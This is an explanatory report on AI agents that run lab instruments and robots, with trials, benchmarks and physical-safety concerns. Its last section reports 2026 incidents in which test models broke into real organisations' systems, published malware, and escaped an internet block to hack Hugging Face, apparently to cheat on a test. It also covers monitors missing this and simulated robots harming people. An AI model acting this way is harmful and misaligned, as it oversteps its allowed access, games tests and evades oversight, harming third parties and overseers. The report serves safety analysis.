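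A script is also easier to check. Engineers can read it, run it hundreds of times against known faults, and keep using exactly the version they tested. If they replace the model with a newer one, the script stays the same. But a script may fail in a situation that its author didn't anticipate and the tests didn't cover, and someone then has to fix it or bring the agent back.

To write the script, the agent has to learn how the laser responds by adjusting real equipment, and some of those adjustments turn out to be wrong. Reviewing the finished script doesn't remove the risks of making them.

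### QuEra's laser

The most detailed trial comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control atoms. Each laser has to stay at an extremely precise frequency. Fast electronics correct small drifts, but a strong disturbance can make the laser settle at the wrong frequency, where it still appears to be locked. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore the right lock and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

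QuEra already had a recovery script, which followed the same steps as a person at the bench. According to noze, it succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. The company then gave Claude access to a test laser through MHS. Four copies of the model took turns. One suggested an improvement, one added it to the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one studied the results. After hundreds of rounds overnight, they had a script that read the instruments, identified the kind of fault and adjusted only the necessary controls, instead of going through every step each time.

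QuEra tested the script without the agent on seven kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. The script restored the lock in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra traced all five failures to one problem with the test equipment, and the script never reported a wrong lock as a success.

The new script is clearly faster than an expert, but the improvement from 58% to 99.3% is a fair measure only if the old script faced a similar mix of faults. The engineers also caused these faults on purpose, but the laser lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the trial, and the system recovered every time. This is encouraging, though 43 successes in a row is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. QuEra had not yet installed the script on its live machines.

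How much human work the agent saved is less clear. QuEra writes that four specialists took two to three weeks to write the old script, whereas Anthropic's account of the same project gives several months. The trial with Claude also took weeks to get going. Engineers reviewed every step, and the laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware. It often paused for approval before steps it judged slightly risky, so some experiments stalled overnight.

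The agent later saved even more time on a second laser. Setting up a laser at a new frequency normally takes weeks, but the agent worked out the settings in one night.

QuEra also had Claude tune the twelve settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency, and here the agent stayed in control throughout. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour, or about 30 times in 19 hours. With the new settings, it ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock. When measured with an independent instrument, these settings performed as well as a specialist's across most of the range and removed a source of noise that the specialist had missed. Claude could check the whole range after every adjustment, which would be very tedious for a person.

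### Dye, bubbles and a trip to the centrifuge

The Carnegie Mellon team used its three machines for a *dose-response experiment*, which measures how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The liquid handler dilutes the substance step by step across a plate, and the plate reader measures each well. The team used a harmless dye in place of a drug.

Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the machines took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor set-up. The plate reader's driver operated the buttons on the screen. Anthropic reports that experiments ran about three times faster than before, but this figure is less informative than the eight hours because Anthropic doesn't specify whether "before" means work by hand or an earlier automated system.

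The team also deliberately created six problems, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system detected all six before any machine moved. Because the test included only one example of each problem, it shows that the checks exist but not how reliable they are.

In the dye experiment, the strongest solutions were so dark that the plate reader could hardly distinguish them, and the results fitted the expected curve poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and repeated the experiment without asking anyone, this time getting a good curve. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that the team had designed the agent to make this decision and that an expert would probably have made the same one. Wasting a plate of dye hardly matters, but the same decision could be a serious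 mistake with a patient's only blood sample, even if every machine stayed within its limits.

At the drug company Genentech, researchers used MHS to automate a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude had to find good speeds for drawing up two liquids, and settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution. Genentech's experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the liquid handler failed to pick up a tip.

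Claude needed help with bubbles, which form easily in protein solutions and make the measured volumes wrong. When the liquid handler reported an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, as a programmer might retry a failed command. This stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the fault was physical, and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to reusable instructions for later runs.

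Each failed attempt left the sample in worse condition, so the next was less likely to succeed. The error message also didn't mention foam, which a person at the bench could have seen.

Some accounts of the trials make the agents seem more independent than they were. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA by repeated heating and cooling, and asks a researcher whether to stop it when it recognises the right moment. Anthropic's description says that the agent stops the reaction. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube during a test for water pollution. Anthropic says the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system first messaged a person, who carried the samples to the centrifuge and later brought them back.

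Other companies combine the model with existing laboratory software. Automata (2026) demonstrated a system that recovers when a plate is in the wrong slot. Its software, LINQ, detected the error and sent it to Claude, which suggested a fix. LINQ then checked the suggestion and changed the plan for the run without operator action. The demonstration comes from the vendor and covers one kind of error, but one advantage is that ordinary software checks the model's proposal before anything moves.

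### Older standards and competing ones

Laboratory instruments had shared standards before MHS. SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018 that developers still maintain, lets instruments describe their functions in a form that other software can read, and lets programs find them on a network. OPC UA LADS, which appeared in January 2024, also covers information such as whether an instrument is properly calibrated.

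The difference is mainly in who or what uses the description. Older standards were designed for programs whose possible actions someone has fixed in advance. An agent chooses its actions during the experiment and may never have used the instrument, so it benefits from notes about weight, timing and common mistakes. Developers of a competing protocol also criticise SiLA 2 for lacking a way to express the physical safety limits of each function, or to reserve an instrument so that two users don't send it conflicting commands. These developers have an interest in finding such gaps. None of the trials compared MHS with SiLA 2 on the same instruments.

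Several groups have proposed alternatives. The Science Context Protocol, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, extends MCP with tighter security and a central hub that plans experiments and passes them to local servers, which manage the work and send back data. *SAIL's Science Context Protocol helps AI agents communicate* reports more than 1,600 tools. The protocol's definition of a tool includes human technicians as well as software, robots and instruments, so a request to a person can have the same form as a request to a machine.

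*PUDA* (2026) puts more emphasis on control and records. Agents choose the next experiment, but their commands reach the instruments only through driver functions that someone has reviewed. The system keeps a lasting record of every command and result. Its developers plan to add a simulator so agents can find errors in a procedure before using real material.

Another system, instrMCP, connects coding agents to instruments through MCP and sorts its tools into "safe", "unsafe" and "dangerous". The laboratory chooses which categories an agent can use, and a separate program scans the agent's code for attempts to bypass the restrictions. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) uses it to test agents on virtual instruments. Such tests are cheap and can't break anything, but a virtual instrument reproduces only the faults its programmers thought of, which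 may well not include problems such as foam.

### From Coscientist to an autonomous laboratory

The idea of a language model running experiments is older than all of these protocols. In December 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that could search the web, read instrument manuals, write code and send it to laboratory equipment, though people still moved sample plates between machines. In one of the simpler tests, a user asked for a pattern such as a red cross, and the system wrote code for a liquid handler to draw it with coloured liquid in the wells of a plate. It also planned and ran a standard chemical reaction. When its code used a wrong command for the heating device, it checked the manual and corrected the mistake.

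By 2026, agents were working on a much larger scale. In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's *cloud laboratory*, an automated laboratory that customers operate over the internet. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply with *cell-free protein synthesis*, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without keeping the cells alive. The protein was harmless and fluorescent, and researchers often use it for tests.

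GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Software first checked that the laboratory could carry out each proposed experiment. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best published result.

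The result depended partly on the robots, because a person with a pipette could not realistically test so many mixtures. A conventional search program with the same equipment might also have found a cheaper mixture. The result covers one protein and one production method, and people still prepared and loaded the ingredients and helped improve the procedures. Even so, the model designed the experiments and learned from the measurements over several rounds, with far less human work per experiment than in the nylon-printing study.

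Ginkgo's laboratory had already solved the connection problem by building its own automated system at great expense. MHS could let smaller laboratories do something similar with the instruments they own. Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write the drivers. Earlier attempts had taken weeks and failed.

### Limits and safety plans

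Anthropic says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight because the model has learned about the physical world from text and images. It also says MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that has no programming interface. Carnegie Mellon worked around this for its plate reader by automating the screen, but that isn't possible with a purely manual microscope, which has no screen. Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build drivers into such devices.

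A laboratory may need safeguards beyond limits on single commands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for emergency stops that work independently of the model, a way to rehearse a procedure without running it, and permanent records that connect each low-level command to its purpose. Sensor readings should come with their age and uncertainty, so that an agent doesn't act on an hour-old temperature. Drivers should declare which commands are safe to repeat, since adding a reagent twice can ruin a sample. QuEra reports that MHS already enforces emergency stops and declared limits at the hardware interface.

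Outsiders have had little opportunity to check such claims. At the end of August 2026, two days after the announcement, the text of the standard was not public, and noze found no licence, written security model or test suite to check whether a driver follows the standard. All the companies and laboratories that reported results were early partners.

Anthropic plans to make the standard open source. Before then, it wants to develop more safety evaluations with its partners, and it is preparing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its rules against misuse and their enforcement. It has promised to publish findings from the research preview as part of its guidance on safe use, but only when it releases the standard. Unless it publishes some of them earlier, outside researchers won't see the safety evidence before the drivers are public.

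## Robots: planning in language and control of movement

Most laboratory instruments can carry out a command such as "set temperature" without further help from the agent, but a robot turning a stiff radiator valve needs new instructions throughout the movement.

Controlling a robot involves two jobs. One is deciding what to do, such as finding a radiator, walking over to it and turning its valve. The other is producing the movements, which means repeatedly telling each joint how far or how hard to move as the robot's weight shifts and its hand meets resistance.

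A general language model is far too slow to control a robot's movement. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested language models on several robots and estimated that moving a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Current models, answering without reasoning first, manage one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A robot walking at a metre a second would cover 2.5 to 5 metres between commands, and could fall before the next one arrived.

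The usual solution is to put a faster control system beneath the language model. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot in which a small neural network sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. This network learned to balance and move by imitating more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion in simulation. It receives only the state of the robot's body, not camera images or words, so another part of the system has to determine where the robot goes.

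Some planning decisions are also urgent. A robot pouring coffee has to stop when the cup is full. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model identifies such moments with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A delay that long could overfill a small cup.

### Calling ready-made skills

In the simplest design, engineers program or train a set of skills in advance, and the language model picks from them with tool calls. Google researchers built an early such system, SayCan, in 2022. As Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains, the language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved harder.

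Berman and colleagues had models steer a simulated four-legged robot by choosing its speed and direction, while a trained walking program moved the legs. On eleven navigation tasks, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The models could handle simple routes but lost track of the robot's position on harder ones. A compass reading helped every model tested.

On a real robot of the same type, no model completed a full loop of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast, looking for a table, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. The robot's legs worked as intended, following the model's mistaken instructions.

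The system that carries out a language model's plan may itself be a large neural network. Many humanoids use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The first plans the task, and the second, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into low-level commands.

### Writing the control program

A language model's slowness matters less when it writes a control program that runs without the model, as Claude did for QuEra's laser. Three Claude models wrote programs that kept the simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

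Anthropic's Project Fetch tested this design on a real robot dog. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to connect to the dog's sensors and program it to retrieve a beach ball. The team that could use Claude Opus 4.1 completed more tasks and worked faster, but Claude could not do the tasks alone.

In a second round of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361.

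The dog still failed to fetch the ball. Claude's program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering the dog by hand had managed the task with some practice, by watching where the ball went after each nudge and correcting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the dog was physically capable of the task. The manufacturer's software moved the legs throughout, so the large gain in speed was in ordinary programming, not in controlling movement.

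Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used a similar design to test nine models on a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save notes. They then attempted the tasks in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

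GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 scored attempts. All nine models received full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra also received them for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models put only five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main problem. In every successful attempt to move a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

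### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movement commands directly. For example, it could control a robot arm that has its gripper on the radiator valve and is given the instruction "turn the valve clockwise".

The software converts the latest camera images and the instruction into numbers and feeds them to the network. The network outputs a movement command, often as seven numbers. Three give the direction and distance the gripper should move, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes it. Here the command might mean "stay in place, rotate five degrees, keep the gripper closed".

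Ordinary control software then works out which joint angles would put the gripper in that position. Electronics in the joints adjust the motors until the joints reach those angles. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. If the gripper has slipped off the valve, the new pictures show it, and the next command can be different.

Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), appeared in 2023. Researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it on 130,000 recorded robot demonstrations. A person usually makes such recordings by operating the robot remotely and repeating a task many times. Each moment of a recording pairs what the cameras showed with the movement the person chose, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. RT-2's largest version gave the robot only one to three commands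 a second.

Later VLAs are smaller and output a series of movements at once. One called π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. But the robot may carry out the last movements in the series based on a picture that is almost a second old. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the model produce a new series before the previous one ends.

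Google DeepMind has tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, in car factories. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placing them in trays in the order each vehicle required. Google DeepMind describes the work as a pilot and gives a success rate of 96%, but the article doesn't include the number of trials.

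The robot maker's chief executive said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training, so the figure measures one well-rehearsed task. Results for the previous version in July varied much more. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 68.4% for picking things up from a table, 45.7% from the floor and 32% for a task with a dustpan.

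Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes the robot had never entered, where it had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), to tidy the living room the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute for each. The robot got no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

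The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to Levi's column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure had first trained the model on a large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. A version with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without the videos, succeeded in 9% of trials (Levi gives 8.3%). Both versions had practised the three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that the robot could do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. It does not show whether the robot could learn a new chore by itself.

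### Can a general model do both jobs?

In July 2026 a specialised model was still much better than a general-purpose one at moving a robot arm. On LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 5.5% of the time when it controlled the gripper directly. MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action (VLA) model, scored 86%.

Berman and colleagues also let language models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing its movements. Every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the language models changed or replaced good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, however, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A supervisor that understands the goal seems most useful on tasks the VLA was not trained on.

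GPT-6 Astra, released in September, narrowed the gap. Robocurve, a company that tests robot models, set a task in which a robot puts a block in a bowl. According to Understanding Robots, the success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra still pauses for seconds between movements. In a harder version of the task, where paper covered the bowl, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes and a specialised model took about seven seconds.

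Some of this delay comes from the harness. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let Astra adjust the speed and send several movements at once, it succeeded in all 10, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13.

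Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because such models react too slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on the robot. The robot would need a smaller model on board in case its internet connection failed. Google DeepMind (2026) already offers such a model, a VLA that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data.

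### Why the results can't be ranked

| System | Task | Setting | Trials | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting brackets into trays | Two car factories | Not given | 96% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulation, with altered rooms | 100 | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | 30 unfamiliar homes | 420 | 56% | Figure |
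| Claude Opus 4.7 | Programming a robot dog | One real robot | 3 | Sensor and programming tasks completed; fetching failed | Anthropic |

The entire gap between Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Helix 2.5 in this table may come from how each company counts a success, so the table doesn't show that Gemini Robotics 2.5 is much more reliable. If a robot puts away each toy successfully 96% of the time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of putting away all 14 toys in a room is 0.96¹⁴, or about 56%. The two robots could therefore be equally reliable with each object if Google DeepMind counted each bracket as a separate attempt.

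Factories are also more predictable than homes. Engineers know which brackets will arrive at a factory and can train the model on them. Physical Intelligence points out that most commercial robots work in such controlled places because current methods can succeed there even if they cope poorly with anything new. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface, but not on one very rough, textured carpet.

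Results from a simulation may not carry over to a real robot. Simulated fingers, for instance, may grip differently from real ones, so handling laundry could be harder or easier for a real robot than the simulated failures suggest. The simulated humanoid also depended on models writing code, whereas the robots in the factories and homes used specialised VLAs.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark can determine which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark because many of its 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It did badly at tasks that required precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. If the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks, a specialised model might have come first.

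Only one of the four results in the table, from Artificial Analysis, comes from an organisation that didn't build the system. Companies that test their own systems can choose which task to test and when to publish. Figure limited this freedom somewhat by fixing the scoring rules in advance and using a single version of the model for each chore, unchanged across all 30 homes.

### Is software or hardware the main limit?

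Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that software is now the main limit on robots. If they are right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. If the main limit is hardware instead, progress depends more on factories, materials and repair workshops, which usually improve more slowly.

Much of the evidence supports their view. The robot dog could return the ball when a person steered it, and Figure's success rate rose from 9% to 56% because of what the model had learned. The recordings used to train VLAs also support it, since a person can make them only if the robot's body can do the task. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter with cameras alone, from more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of tests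 for humanoids admits that he had expected such tasks to require a sense of force.

A shortage of training data is another obstacle, and better programming alone won't remove it. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but there was no comparable store of robot movements. Figure collects videos through a phone app and wearable cameras. Levi reports more than 86,000 weekly active participants, who together add about 35 minutes of video every second. Simulation can supply some of the missing data. Google DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene.

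The roboticist Rodney Brooks has doubted that language models will help robotics much. Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes his view that language is "not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". GPT-6 Astra's success with blocks and bottles suggests that this is too strong, but its trouble with precise movements fits a milder version of the claim.

It is harder to tell whether robot hands are limited by control or by hardware. Google DeepMind acknowledges that tasks with many-fingered hands remain difficult. In its July tests, the same hand unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. The hand was evidently strong and flexible enough to turn a bulb, so the trouble was probably in lining up the thread. Either better control or more sensitive fingertips might solve that.

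Other problems are clearly physical. In a Robocurve experiment with arms that cost $2,999 each, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of place. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists long battery life, low maintenance and an affordable price among the things a home robot would still need. Greengard describes care homes in Japan where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using the machines within days.

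On balance, Yudkowsky and Soares seem right about what a robot can do in a test, where most of the recent gains have come from software and data. Their claim does less to explain why so few people own a general-purpose robot. An expensive machine that engineers repair overnight can succeed in a test, but a care home needs one that works every day and saves more labour than it takes to maintain.

### Robots in use

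About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. A language model could not simply start giving orders to most industrial robots. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the large majority of those deployed follow fixed scripts or have a person operating them remotely.

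The federation's total doesn't show how many robots are humanoids or use recent AI models. In one of the larger humanoid trials, at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025, a Figure robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot with a 4% error rate per part would make about three mistakes an hour that a person or another system would have to catch.

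Home robots are at an earlier stage. In 2026, the company 1X was taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid with basic autonomous abilities. For chores that are unfamiliar to the robot, the owner can schedule a session in which a person supervises it remotely and may be able to see inside the home.

### What a body changes for safety

A robot's mistake may cause harm immediately, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog towards a small rubbish bin. The model detected the bin but misjudged its position and described the path as safe. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. The accident could have been more serious if a heavier robot had walked into a child.

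A model that behaves well in conversation may behave worse when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the researchers described the situations in text, the models nearly always acted safely. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in a real home, but they show that a text-only test can miss them.

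Models can misunderstand instructions, but they also follow dangerous ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the Robocurve experiment with the overheating arms. The company asked three models to perform five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll and none of the other 80. GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100 and completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted. The specialised model MolmoAct2 completed only 6 of 71, which Robocurve attributes to limited skill rather than caution. Such models will need other safeguards as their skill improves.

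Models also differ in how they respond to events outside their task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated armed delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

Google DeepMind uses a language model to check a robot's decisions. In the company's own test, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of disguised unsafe requests, compared with 82% for the planning model it replaced. The company also reports that a new method for checking the robot's reasoning as it moves increased safe task completion by 43% when people were nearby.

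If a company discovers a fault in a chatbot, it can switch the model off for everyone at once, as it can with robots that depend on its servers. A robot that runs its model on board may keep working without a connection, so someone may have to go and turn it off. A physical fault, like the chip that moved out of place, takes even longer to fix, because a technician has to reach every robot or the owners have to send them back.

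Cutting the power to a humanoid robot can be dangerous because it needs power to stay upright. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, a humanoid that received no commands collapsed to the floor, and a real one could fall on the person who had just pressed the emergency stop. Industrial safety rules were developed for arms bolted to the floor behind a fence, with a gate that cuts the power when someone opens it. Newer rules also allow arms to work beside people if their speed and force stay low. In 2025 an international committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. BMW used the older method for its humanoid, putting up extra barriers, but this would hardly be practical in a home.

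## What a connected system may do and what it is able to do

The barriers around BMW's humanoid robot limit where it can go, whatever its software outputs. Most AI agents have no such barrier. People deploy an agent for certain tasks, but its passwords, tools and network connections determine what it can do.

*Permitted actions* are those the deployer intends a system to take, and *possible actions* are those its connections allow. Suppose a building's caretaker asks an agent to keep the boiler room at 18 degrees and gives it the password for the heating system. The agent has permission to change one setting, but the password also lets it turn off the heating in every flat, silence the alarms and lock the caretaker out of the account.

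The gap between what an agent may do and what it is able to do causes no harm while the agent works as intended. But if the agent makes a mistake, follows a prompt injection or pursues its task in a way nobody foresaw, what it is able to do determines how bad the result can be.

### How the two come apart

When a connected system is able to do more than it may, the simplest cause is a password or other credential that gives it too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with security agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person using it.

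In one example, a company lets an agent change any file on its computers so that the agent can install updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting security records that the employee had no permission to delete. Security engineers call this pattern a *confused deputy*, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program to use its broader permissions for them.

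A tool can also do more than its description suggests. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so it can't detect that a function called "check boiler" also restarts the boiler. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that some tools load new code while running.

A misconfigured network can also connect a computer to the internet when its owner believes it is offline. A building may contain locks and thermostats that someone put online years ago to use with a phone app and then forgot about.

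### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Such tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, so both companies had run them without some of the safeguards in their released products.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real systems during testing, and the company found a fourth in August. In each, Claude had to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems Claude could attack, so the permitted actions were also unclear.

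The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while publishing malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed the software. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

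In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, relying heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It revised this view in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the targets were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. The internal model, which had stopped in the original test, carried on in most of the reruns.

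Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and reasoned with bias, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still believes that none of the four cases would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the models' conduct determined whether they took place. Isolation remains important because two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

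Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model used it for unauthorised actions. Isolation could not have been the remedy there, because the institute had given the model access deliberately.

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents exploited flaws in this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI attributes this mainly to agents trying to cheat on a very hard test by finding the solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,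 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

A list of a capable agent's connections never covers everything it can do, because it can also act on whatever it can reach through flaws that nobody has found yet. An engineer who listed these agents' connections would have written down one software service and no internet access.

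Both companies were slow to notice. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched old records, and the two affected organisations it was first able to reach hadn't detected anything. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned afterwards that its own agents were responsible.

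OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it should have applied more of its product safeguards to internal tests. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, it had improved that system by studying this incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. When Anthropic ran a similar check, one set of monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

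OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The harm in all these cases was digital. The agents copied data and credentials, deleted records and took control of computers, and neither company reported physical damage. The kind of harm depended partly on what the computers were used for. Hugging Face's servers store models and datasets, but similar access to a computer that runs a building's heating would have allowed physical effects too.

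### Devices that were already online

By 2016, shops were selling internet-connected thermostats, light bulbs, fridges and cars, as Schneier noted in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*. He called their sensors, their actuators and the computers between them a "world-sized robot" that people were building without realising it.

An AI agent may need no new hardware to affect a room. When someone unlocks their front door with a phone app, the app typically sends a command to the manufacturer's server, which passes it on to the lock. The server checks the account but generally can't tell whether a person or a program is using it. An agent that knows the password, or controls a browser in which the owner has logged in, can therefore send the same command.

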